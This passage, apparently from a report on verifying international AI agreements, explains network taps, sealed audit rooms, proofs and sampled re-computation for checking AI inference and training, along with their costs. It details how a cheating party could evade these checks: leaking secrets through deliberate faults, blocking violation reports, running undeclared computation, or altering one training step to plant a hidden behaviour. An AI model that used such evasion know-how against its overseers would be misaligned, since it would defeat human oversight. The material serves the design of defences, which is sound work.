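In this design, each side's electronics need to satisfy only that side. The parts that both must inspect are simple and mostly made of glass. An optical splitter can be two glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. Inspectors can check it with a microscope. A one-way link has a laser but no detector at one end, and a detector but no laser at the other. It can also include an isolator, which blocks light travelling backward, and the prover can attach splitters to detect any that gets through. Either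 side should be able to remove a part without advance notice and take it to a laboratory.

A chatbot's answer would pass through the system as follows.

1. A splitter on the cable leaving a group of servers sends a copy of all traffic to a device made by the verifier, called a network tap. The tap computes hashes of the traffic using fixed circuits, with no software to attack.
2. The tap sends out the hashes. It adds no times, because the last digits of a time could carry a hidden message. Each side records when the hashes arrive.
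3. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of the tap's output. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them. Any piece of traffic has only one correct hash, so the tap can't replace it with a secret unnoticed.
4. The light itself could still carry a message in small changes of wavelength or timing. The prover's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends the bits on as new light, at times the tap doesn't control. A further splitter returns some of this light to the tap, which checks that the prover hasn't changed the bits.
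5. The prover stores the original traffic. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the prover's building.
6. The prover supplies the matching data to at least three separate groups of computers in the room. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each group checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and decides whether it obeyed the rules.
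7. If all three agree, their verdict leaves the room through the same kind of splitters and regenerated signals.

A retelling for a wider audience calls this arrangement the "Glass Perimeter", because the boundary between the two sides is literally glass.

For the comparison in step 3, the prover can't recompute the tap's signatures on its hashes without the verifier's private key. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same message, so a dishonest tap could send information by choosing among them. The two sides should therefore use a method that allows only one valid signature per message.

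Repeating a neural network's computation also takes a fast AI chip, and one side may have to buy its chips from the other's allies. Cankaya suggests using a small trusted computer to control the fast untrusted one. The small computer sends the inputs to the fast chip but withholds the prover's claimed answer. Without that answer, the fast chip can reliably produce a match only by doing the computation. The small computer then compares the two answers. This lets a country check large computations even if it can make only simple chips.

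These checks don't help if data can leave the servers by another route, such as radio or the power cables. Cankaya thinks defenders can use shielding, filters and jamming to keep this hidden traffic below a few kilobits a second, but doesn't expect them to eliminate it. At one kilobit a second, copying out a one-terabyte neural network would take about 250 years. But that rate carries about 125 characters of text a second, which is enough for a cheater to use one undeclared chatbot.

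The system remains a proposal. Cankaya says the cross-checking of taps still needs engineering tests, and nobody has built the hard-wired device that the system needs to remove hidden messages from network traffic. The system also suits chatbots better than training. To monitor training, the taps would have to enclose the whole cluster or handle the much faster connections between its chips.

### Leaking a secret by failing

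The verifier's computers in the sealed room handle the prover's most valuable data, and they can leak it by giving wrong answers. No verdict leaves the room when the computers disagree, so if one of them disagrees with the others whenever a secret bit is 1, the verifier can infer the bit from whether a verdict arrives. Cankaya acknowledges this and proposes that the two sides agree on a normal fault rate and investigate if the actual rate exceeds it.

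The draft counts such a fault as leaking one bit, but it can leak more. Suppose the room carries out 1,000 audits a day, reports on each separately, and is allowed one fault a day. The choice of which audit to spoil conveys about 10 bits, so a dishonest computer could leak a 256-bit key in 26 days without exceeding the limit. If the room released one verdict for the whole day, a fault would reveal only one bit, and leaking the key would take more than eight months. The prover should therefore limit the number of separate verdicts as well as the number of faults.

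Cankaya writes that even a few leaked bits may matter but does not settle how many are acceptable. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so the prover can guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

The prover can also make its computers fail on purpose. If nothing can leave the room unless the computers agree, the prover's computers can block a report of a violation by disagreeing with it. This would trigger an investigation, but the prover could blame a cosmic ray or a software error, since either can cause the same disagreement. That excuse becomes less believable the more often the prover uses it. If one in 1,000 computations breaks the rules and the verifier audits 10,000 a day, the prover would have to cause about ten disagreements every day, all on audits that found violations.

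Cankaya relies throughout on the reasoning that a covert cheat fails if inspectors catch it even once. But a cheat can practise on a secret copy of the equipment until an attack works reliably. Before using the system, the two sides would therefore need to test it for ordinary errors and agree on how much the prover must disclose when something goes wrong.

### Shared flaws and domestic chips

Cross-checking works only if the computers don't share a weakness. If each of three independent computers has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance that all three do is one in a million. If half of that 1 percent comes from a part they have in common, the chance rises to about one in 200. Computers can share a flaw even if their suppliers don't collude. Rowhammer, for example, affects many memory chips because of the way manufacturers build them.

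Cankaya proposes using different hardware, different software and as little shared code as possible. The computers must still produce identical output, which is easier if the output is very short. This diversity is realistic for the small computers that do the comparing, but harder to achieve for the fast AI chips because so few companies can make them.

Each side also needs at least one computer it can trust. Cankaya argues that a government should distrust any chip made or assembled outside its own country, even after inspecting it. Reconfigurable chips with protected supply chains already exist and are used in air-defence communications. But many countries have no chip factory. They would have to rely on an ally or on something like the trojan-resilient circuits, which Bronchain and colleagues suggest for such countries.

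A domestic chip still has to match its design, but the government relying on it can watch the factory, question the staff and test as many samples as it likes. It doesn't have to convince a rival or reveal how the factory works. This makes the third premise much easier to satisfy, which is probably the greatest advantage of cross-checking over a mutually trusted chip.

A commenter in the forum discussion of the draft objected that rivals would still need a trusted way to track chips so that they could find undeclared data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but considered it more political than technical and left it out of the design.

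### The case for trusted chips anyway

Cankaya's system provides evidence about past work but can't enforce promises about the future. A guarantee processor could enforce them, and it could travel with each AI chip instead of depending on a sealed room in every data centre. Rivals could share sealed rooms to reduce the number needed, but secret data would then have to leave the buildings it came from.

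A trusted chip could also control what leaves the sealed room. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues designed TrustGuard, in which a small gatekeeper called the Sentry sits between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The Sentry checks the computer's work by repeating the arithmetic on its own circuits before letting any output through. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the description of one prototype is only 3,543 lines long, short enough to make a formal proof realistic. If both sides accepted such a gatekeeper, they wouldn't need to have a rival's computer in the room, where it could leak secrets by failing on purpose.

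Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate checking processor can be open to inspection without exposing the trade secrets in the AI chip. They also suggest using a reconfigurable chip. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and its owners can load different but equivalent versions of the circuit, so a trojan's designer can't predict what each part of the chip will do.

The two approaches can be combined. Cankaya's warning is about general-purpose processors and AI chips, and the arms-control record that supports it does not rule out very simple devices. The master circuit that Bronchain and colleagues describe needs a few hundred gates, few enough for both sides to examine every one. Rivals could start with cross-checking, since most of the parts already exist, and later replace some of the guarded equipment with small chips that both sides have inspected.

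## Proving or repeating each computation

A slow chip that both sides trust may be able to check an AI chip's work even though it can't do that work itself, because checking an answer can take far fewer steps than finding it. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Report*, treat hardware trojans as one case of the general problem of having to rely on a result from a machine that an outsider supplied. If the check is sound, a trojan in the AI chip can't make anyone accept a wrong result, so nobody has to inspect that chip to be sure of its answers. A trojan could still leak the data the chip handles, so the two sides would have to control what leaves the chip.

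### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, is unusually easy to check. Suppose an untrusted machine receives two *n*-by-*n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* as their product. Repeating the work would take *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test, in which the verifier picks a column *r* of *n* random numbers and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

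For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), while *Cr* is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error because the second entry of *r* multiplies the column containing it by zero.

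If *C* is wrong, some row of *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number. For any choice of the other entries of *r*, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this number makes the row's total zero. A verifier who picks each entry at random from *q* possible values therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/*q*. If the entries can only be 0 or 1, this limit is one half, and 20 independent repetitions reduce it to less than one in a million. The verifier must keep *r* secret until the machine returns *C*, because anyone who knows *r* can construct a wrong matrix that passes.

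Each test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 16,384 that is about 800 million, 5,500 times fewer than the 4.4 trillion needed to repeat the full matrix multiplication. By the earlier estimate, 1,600 chips made at 130 nanometres would match one AI chip, so one of them could do the arithmetic fast enough to check every product. But it would have to read three matrices every 4 thousandths of a second, or more than 300 gigabytes a second, so it would more plausibly check a random sample. The saving also depends on the matrices' shape. When a chatbot works out the next token for a single user, one of the matrices has only one row, and checking the product takes as much work as computing it.

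### From one product to a whole program

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from 1992, extends the idea of testing at a random point to very long sums. Suppose the prover claims that 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The verifier could add 0, 2, 3 and 6 itself, but with 30 variables there would be about a billion cases, and the protocol lets the verifier check the total without adding them all.

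1. The prover adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the formula that remains, 5*x* + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, where the formula gives 23. The prover now has to show that the original expression, with *x* fixed at 4, adds up to 23 over the two cases for *y*. It sends 7*y* + 8, whose values are 8 and 15.
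3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 10, where this formula gives 78. It then works out the original expression at (4, 10) for itself, and also gets 78.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* at random from many values, the false line almost certainly differs from the true one there. The prover is then left with another false claim, and the verifier checks the final claim directly. With 30 variables, the verifier needs 30 rounds instead of a billion additions.

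To check a whole program, engineers rewrite it as layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer uses the results of the one before. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer's results to a claim about a random combination of the previous layer's results. Repeating this layer by layer eventually produces a claim about the program's inputs.

If the inputs include a secret neural network, the prover first commits to the network's numbers with a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the numbers, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The prover gives the verifier the root. If the network has a billion numbers, the prover can later reveal any one of them with about 30 hashes that link it to the root. The prover can also derive the verifier's random choices from hashes of the messages so far, which turns the conversation into a file that anyone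 can check later. A proof is succinct if it is much shorter and quicker to check than the computation itself. It is zero-knowledge if the prover also masks its messages so that they reveal nothing except that the statement is true.

The extra work comes from accounting for every intermediate number. An ordinary processor overwrites most of these numbers almost at once, but a prover has to encode and hash them. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as rounding, need look-ups in a table, and the prover must prove each look-up. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion look-ups to prove one 4,096-token run of a network with 32 billion parameters.

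Matrix multiplication takes more computation than any other part of running a network, but it can be one of the faster parts to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the multiplications involving the network's weights took only 4 to 6 seconds to prove. Softmax, a step that turns scores into proportions, took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time.

### A slow chip checking a fast one

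*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presented the first hardware design for a proof system of this kind. Provers at the time needed at least 100,000 times as much computation as the program they were proving. But the energy a circuit uses falls roughly with the cube of its feature size, so moving from 350 to 7 nanometres could cut energy use by a factor of up to 125,000. An untrusted factory with the newest process could therefore make a chip that runs the program and proves the result, while a trusted factory with an old process could make the chip that checks the proofs.

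They compared the cost of the pair, called Zebra, with that of a chip from the trusted factory doing the whole job alone. Zebra won only under these conditions:

- More than a decade of manufacturing progress separates the two factories.
- The computation consists naturally of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a prime. Comparisons, operations on single bits and even ordinary computer integers make the rewritten program much larger.
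- The computation is large, with tens of thousands of operations, and thousands of them can run side by side.

The pair roughly broke even on a standard signal-processing transform at 1,024 points and did two to three times better at larger sizes. It did about twice as well on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve operations, a building block of cryptography. These figures come from circuit synthesis, simulation and a cost model, because nobody manufactured the chips. Even where the pair did better, it used orders of magnitude more resources than trusting the fast chip would.

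Checking used most of the energy. For the largest transform, the old-process verifier used 17,000 microjoules on computation and the prover used 150. The verifier also needs random questions prepared in advance, and preparing them takes at least as much work as the computation itself. Wahby and colleagues assumed that a trusted party would prepare them once for thousands of machines and deliver them on encrypted hard drives, about one 10-terabyte drive a day for each busy system. Wahby, Ji and colleagues acknowledge in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017) that the original cost calculations left out this preparation.

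The advantage would probably be smaller for rivals with an inspectable 130-nanometre chip, because it shrinks as the trusted process improves, and the design's trusted processes were all 180 nanometres or older. Freivalds' check is more efficient for multiplying matrices of whole numbers, because the fast chip doesn't have to do extra work to prove its result.

### What it costs to prove an AI's answer

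Provers have become far more efficient since then. The table compares zkLLM, an academic system from 2024, with Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026. All the figures are from Solberg.

| System | Network | Tokens | Chip | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds | Yes |
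| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token) | 24 prompts of 1,024 | Nvidia H100 | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | The same | 16,384 | The same | 398 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters (3.3 billion used per token) | 4,096 | The same | 84.7 seconds | No |

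For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the network. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same prompts. To prove every answer, a data centre would need dozens of times as many chips, but proving one randomly chosen answer in 1,000, at 50 times the work, would add only 5 percent to its computation.

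The owner also has to run a version of the network that uses only whole numbers, because these systems prove whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5, the most likely next token differs from the original network's about 14 percent of the time, but scores on standard tests fell by less than two points for the two Qwen3 networks.

Solberg's proofs are also unsafe to give to a rival, because about 19,000 of them would reveal the network's weights. A computer inside a sealed room, like the one Cankaya proposes, could still check them and report only the verdict. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

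Song's own system leaves the network unchanged and proves only randomly chosen blocks of its computation, allowing for small rounding differences. At the default setting, an owner could skip almost half the computation on every answer and never fail the check. Reducing the share an owner could skip to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315. The prototype took 450 seconds for a network of only 0.6 billion parameters, even with fewer than 315 samples.

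Song also points out that if an honest owner sometimes can't produce a proof, the failures can reveal secrets, as disagreements in the sealed room can.

### Repeating a random sample

Repeating a computation takes about as much computing as doing it once, which is far less than proving it, but both sides must accept the computers that repeat it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes repetition its first choice and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. In that design, the verifier receives hashes of all the records before it picks which computations the sealed room will repeat and compare. Otherwise the prover could prepare honest records only for the computations it knew the verifier would pick.

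The sampling formula for chips also applies to auditing answers, except that each audit repeats a computation instead of destroying a chip. Suppose a data centre answers 10 million questions a day. If 1 percent of the answers break the rules, 300 audits again have a 95 percent chance of finding one, and they repeat only 0.003 percent of the day's work. If only 1,000 answers a day break the rules, 3,000 daily audits have a 26 percent chance of finding one each day and a 95 percent chance over ten days. Those audits repeat 0.03 percent of the work, whereas proving the same sample, at 50 times the original computation, would add 1.5 percent. A single forbidden answer would almost certainly escape any sample small enough to be practical.

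Auditing a training run takes more preparation, because repeating a step requires the network's weights as they were just before it. For a network with 405 billion parameters, each copy of the weights is about 810 gigabytes, so saving one for every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 million gigabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps cuts that to 81,000 gigabytes, but the trainer would then have to replay about 500 steps on average to reach the step being audited. Thirty such audits would repeat about 15 percent of the run.

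### Why repeated results differ

Even when nobody cheats, running the same network twice on the same input often gives slightly different numbers. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

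An AI chip splits each long sum among many units. Sometimes it combines their partial sums in whatever order they finish. Often the order is fixed but depends on the software, the type of chip, or how many users' questions the server is handling at once. Solberg points out that if a tiny difference in the sum changes one token of an answer, every later token can change too. An honest prover could then fail a comparison of hashes.

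Freivalds' check fails for the same reason. Computing *A*(*Br*) adds the numbers in a different order from computing *Cr*, so the results round differently and the check rejects correct products. Whole numbers avoid both problems, since their sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow.

Programmers can make floating-point results repeatable by fixing the order of operations. On a busy server, this requires batch-invariant kernels, small programs for the AI chip that add each user's numbers in the same order however many users there are. Verde, a system for checking machine-learning computations, uses reproducible operators, which fix the order so that different types of chip get identical results. Software on an ordinary processor can also predict the exact results of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, if it knows the conditions of the run. A verifier might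 therefore not need the same chips as the prover.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much overhead exact repeatability adds to training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). Solberg measured the overhead of running a whole-number network.

| Work made repeatable | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s, 2,048-token sequences | 1.6% more time |
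| The same, 4,096 tokens | 3.9% more time |
| The same, 8,192 tokens | 8.2% more time |
| One part of that training alone (the backward pass of attention) | 23 to 82% more time |
| Adding up results across the chips in one server, with standard software | 64 or 89% less bandwidth, depending on the setting |
| Answering 32 users at once with Qwen2.5 in whole numbers (Solberg) | 21% fewer tokens per second than with 8-bit floating point |

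The bandwidth loss matters for large networks, which often split every layer across the chips in a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the chips to hide most of the delay by computing while they wait, but have not tested this on a full run. Thinking Machines, an AI company that trains with repeatable software, has reported an overhead of 5 percent.

Another option is to repeat the computation and accept small differences caused by numerical noise. Token-DiFR, a method listed by the research fellowship programme MATS, does this for a network's answers. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly separated honest answers from those of a network whose numbers had been rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money. A version that also compares compressed fingerprints of the network's internal values needed only two tokens. But a cheat can hide changes within any tolerance wide enough to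 allow for ordinary noise, and a rival state could try changes much smaller than 4-bit rounding.

If computations can be repeated exactly, rivals can also settle disagreements with little extra computation. Verde uses refereed delegation, in which several machines do the same job and keep hashes of their progress. If their final results differ, a referee compares the hashes from halfway through, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons find the first step on which the machines disagree, and the referee repeats only that step. Song notes that the method needs at least one honest machine. In the sealed room, each side supplies a machine that it trusts, and a small checking chip might serve as referee if the machines narrowed the dispute to a single operation.

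### A proposal for proving whole training runs

Proofs of training lag well behind proofs of inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves one step of fine-tuning (a limited form of training) on a 13-billion-parameter network in about 250 seconds on an A100. *zkLLMPoT* reports 131 seconds for a 512-token check on a network of that size, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights, which change at every training step.

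Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a trainer could prove a frontier training run with single-digit-percent overhead by combining proofs with sampling. Before training, the trainer commits to the initial weights, the data and a full description of the procedure. At every step it publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer, and a network tap records what the servers send each other. The auditor later picks a step and some entries at random. The trainer repeats that step on ordinary AI chips and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries follow from the committed ones. The proof covers the actual floating-point operations, including rounding, so the trainer doesn't need a whole-number version of the network.

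If 1 percent of a matrix's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the error only once in 10²⁰ attempts. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, proving one full training step this way is estimated to take 1,024 AI chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. About 10,000 small checks and a few hundred larger ones would cost $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget. The total overhead is 2 to 10 percent, most of it for making the training repeatable.

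Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have so far measured only parts of this. Their repeatability figures come from a network about one-sixtieth as large, on a single server. In their tests, hashing added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, but their total assumes that better software will cut this to between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. Their figures for proving rest on assumed speeds. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the floating-point calculations by which a full language model learns from its errors, even for a network of a million parameters. They call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the scheme. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or networks that use only some of their parameters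 for each token, all of which are now common.

The sampling also catches some kinds of cheating more reliably than others. If a trainer used twice as much data as declared, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99 percent chance of revealing it. But if someone altered a single step out of 100,000 to plant a hidden behaviour in the network, fewer than 11,000 checks would leave roughly a 90 percent chance that none fell on that step. Even a check that did could miss the change, because most checks examine only one operation within a step.

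Large clusters occasionally miscalculate without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A cheat could therefore pass off a false result as an honest error, as in the sealed room.

### Work that nobody stated

Like attestation, proofs and repeated computations confirm the stated work but don't show that the owner's machines did nothing else. Song states that a proof in *FlashProve-Next* shows possession of a valid record, not which chip did the work. An owner could run a forbidden project all day and compute an innocent record afterwards. This takes at least as much computing as doing the innocent work originally, so it wouldn't save a company money, but a government hiding a weapons project might consider the expense small.

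The verifier needs evidence that the prover hasn't left out any computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires the repeated computations to account for all the traffic that the taps recorded, so unexplained traffic suggests hidden work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a simple version of this check. Servers training a model together must exchange results at every step, so counting the exchanges reveals any undeclared steps without a cryptographic proof.

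Taps between servers don't capture what the chips inside one server send each other. A forbidden network small enough to fit on one server could run there with very little outside traffic, in the time that declared work leaves free. The overview proposes accounting for the machines' time and other resources, and wiping their memory so that hidden data can't stay there between jobs. The engineering firm Amodo Design has published a first test of memory wiping. None of these measures covers undeclared machines.

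## Total cost, and who would pay it

The fifth premise is that verification costs less than the rivals gain from cooperating. Each overhead given so far is for a single technique, and these overheads range from almost nothing to many times the original work. A government or company deciding whether to pay needs the total cost, which depends heavily on how many machines share it.

### Three kinds of cost

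Some costs arise once for each design. Engineers have to write the specification, prove that the design meets it and lay out the chip, and outside experts have to certify the result. For a small processor, the proof is a modest part of these costs. Brock and Hunt spent 20 months on the design and main proof of FM9001. At a salary of $300,000 a year each, that work would cost $1 million. AI is reducing the labour involved.

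The process node matters more. Suppose all the one-off work costs $20 million for a small checking chip on an old node and $500 million for a large chip on a leading one. (These and the other prices in this example are round numbers for illustration.) If the factory makes 10,000 chips, that work adds $2,000 to the cost of each chip on the old node and $50,000 on the leading one. If it makes a million, the work adds $20 and $500.

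Other costs recur with every chip, such as silicon area, packaging and a sealed enclosure. The cost per chip of inspection samples depends on whether inspectors test a fixed number or a fixed share. Destroying 300 chips takes 3 percent of a batch of 10,000 but 0.03 percent of a million. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a fixed share, such as one finished device in 1,000, which costs about the same per chip at any volume. At that rate, if 1,000 devices have been altered, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

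Running costs include lost speed, energy, audits and guards. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the verifier's sensors, and suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts and seals. Most of this work depends on the number of buildings, so it costs less per chip at a large site.

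The budget below assumes that each AI chip costs $40,000 to buy and run for four years and has its own monitoring chip. In the small case, one site holds 10,000 AI chips. In the large case, ten sites hold 100,000 each.

| Cost | Assumption | Per AI chip, 10,000 chips | Per AI chip, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, proof, design and certification | $20 million once | $2,000 | $20 |
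| Inspection samples | 300 monitoring chips at $20,000 each, mostly for imaging | $600 | $6 |
| Monitoring chip and enclosure | $600 each | $600 | $600 |
| Guards and audits | $3 million a year per site | $1,200 | $120 |
| Lost speed and extra energy | 2% of $40,000 | $800 | $800 |
| Total | | $5,200 (13%) | $1,546 (3.9%) |

At high volume, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the hardware beside each AI chip and from how much it slows the chip. Petrie and Aarne also want three things whose costs are easy to leave out of such a budget: false alarms should be rare, repairs should remain possible, and debugging should be as easy as before. If false alarms permanently disabled one AI chip in 200, that alone would add $200 per chip.

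### How much of the machine must be auditable

A simple model gives the cost of the extra computing. Let the cost of a machine without any auditing be 1. If a share *s* of its computing must be auditable, and auditable computing costs *m* times as much as the ordinary kind, the auditable part costs *sm* and the rest costs 1 − *s*. The total is 1 − *s* + *sm*, which is an increase of

*s*(*m* − 1).

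If the whole machine must be auditable, *s* is 1. If only a monitor must be, *s* can be 1/192, the relative size Petrie and Aarne want for their guarantee processor.

| Cost of auditable computing (*m*) | Increase if the whole machine is auditable | Increase if only the monitor is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 300% | 1.6% |
| 10 times | 900% | 4.7% |
| 100 times | 9,900% | 52% |

The formula applies when the monitor takes over a share of the machine's existing work. If the owner instead keeps the whole AI chip and adds a monitor beside it, the increase is *sm*, or 2.1, 5.2 and 52 percent.

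The multiplier for energy can differ from the one for purchase price. By the earlier estimate, a 130-nanometre chip needs about 33 times as much energy as a modern AI chip for the same work, and a 28-nanometre chip about five times as much. An added monitor of that size would therefore raise energy use by 17 percent at 130 nanometres and by 2.5 percent at 28. If electricity makes up a tenth of the machine's lifetime cost, the extra energy raises the total by only 1.7 percent and 0.25 percent, respectively.

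A monitor that makes the AI chip wait costs far more than its size suggests, because the delay slows the whole machine. A 10 percent slowdown is worse than using a monitor that costs ten times as much per calculation but keeps up with the chip.

### How much overhead people might accept

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would consider an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent insignificant in ordinary circumstances. They put the limit at 5 percent if regulation requires the hardware, and at 20 percent with high-level political support. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally below 1 percent.

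For a tolerance *t*, the model allows *m* to be at most 1 + *t*/*s*.

| Tolerated increase | Highest *m* for a whole machine | Highest *m* for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 1.02 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 39 |

Nobody could build a whole AI machine from inspectable old chips within these limits. A small monitor could stay within them much more easily, especially if governments badly want the agreement.

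Distrust between rivals can add enough overhead to use up that margin. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which each of two blocs supplies a guarantee processor, all data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc might also build an enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie write that raising the overhead from 5 to 10 percent in this way "would not be fatal", but by their rough scale, 10 percent is already more than regulation alone would justify.

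All these limits come from people who design such systems and want others to adopt them, so the limits are weak evidence of what buyers would pay. Cankaya's limits are partly a forecast about politics, and Cankaya thinks it would be sensible to pay huge costs to avoid an AI catastrophe.

### Why the market supplies too little security

George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden defects can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Ross Anderson later applied the idea to computer security. Suppose a secure chip costs $105 to make and is worth $110 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $85 and is worth $90. If half the chips on sale are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of $100. Makers of secure chips lose at least $5 on each sale and leave the market. Buyers are left with insecure chips, although they would have paid $106 for a chip they knew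 was secure.

Hastings adds that buyers can measure speed easily. If a company gives up some speed for a security feature, its chip looks worse in benchmarks, and its customers can't see the added security. Each company does better by leaving the feature out, whatever its competitors do, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

Sellers also have less reason to prevent attacks because their customers suffer most of the harm. And when several companies could fix a flaw, each can wait for the others to do it. For example, the makers of the memory chips, the circuits that control them, or the operating system could deal with Rowhammer, a memory flaw that lets attackers flip bits.

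AI developers have a similar reason not to go first. A developer with a fixed budget that pays a 20 percent overhead gets 17 percent less computing. If its computing capacity normally doubles every six months, this sets it back about seven weeks. A 5 percent overhead sets it back 13 days. Neither delay grows as long as the overhead stays the same, but a developer in a close race may refuse even a 13-day delay.

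Monitored machines may also lose work to unmonitored ones. If they cost 10 percent more to rent, customers who gain nothing from monitoring will choose unmonitored machines, and so will anyone with something to hide. The monitored machines could then show no violations, partly because the work that most needed checking had moved to unmonitored ones.

### Giving someone a reason to pay

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple answer the used-car argument with the example of odometers, which let sellers prove how far a car had travelled and made buyers more willing to pay for a good one. Hardware could likewise let an AI developer prove that a model passed a safety test without handing the model to an auditor. It could also make governments more willing to allow exports of AI chips that can enforce limits on their use.

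A seller can recover the cost of verification if it brings in enough new customers. A seller that earns a 50 percent margin on each chip and spends 4 percent of the price on verification breaks even once sales rise by about 9 percent, because a 46 percent margin on 109 chips yields slightly more profit than a 50 percent margin on 100. But a chip's certificate has commercial value only to customers who trust the chip's maker and the chip's protection against tampering.

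Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect companies to develop the technology on their own. They think no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and that companies tend to underinvest in public safety because most of the benefit goes to others. They propose a three-year public research programme, at about $30 million, to build a working prototype and publish the specifications for industry to use. Spread over a million AI chips, that is $30 each, so if their estimate is even roughly right, the research is the easiest part to pay for.

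A rule can solve the sellers' dilemma by making them all add the same feature, so that none loses customers by adding it. Hastings and Sethumadhavan propose that users, companies and governments share the burden of security. Hastings's *FAIRSHARE* proposal would require each device to use a set share of its energy or processor time for security, and the device would record how much it used. A company could still compete by finding a defence that gives more protection for the same loss of speed.

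A company could meet a minimum budget with a defence that achieves little, and a device could misreport how much it devotes to defence. The requirement also binds only the companies a government can regulate. If a foreign competitor is exempt, customers abroad can still buy its faster chip, which is the same problem a treaty between rivals has to solve.

### The trusted foundry programme

A government can also pay for security as a customer. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, describes how the US Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 to secure chips for weapons and intelligence systems. IBM was the first supplier. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the department decides whether to trust the chips by assessing the people and processes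 involved in designing, making and distributing them.

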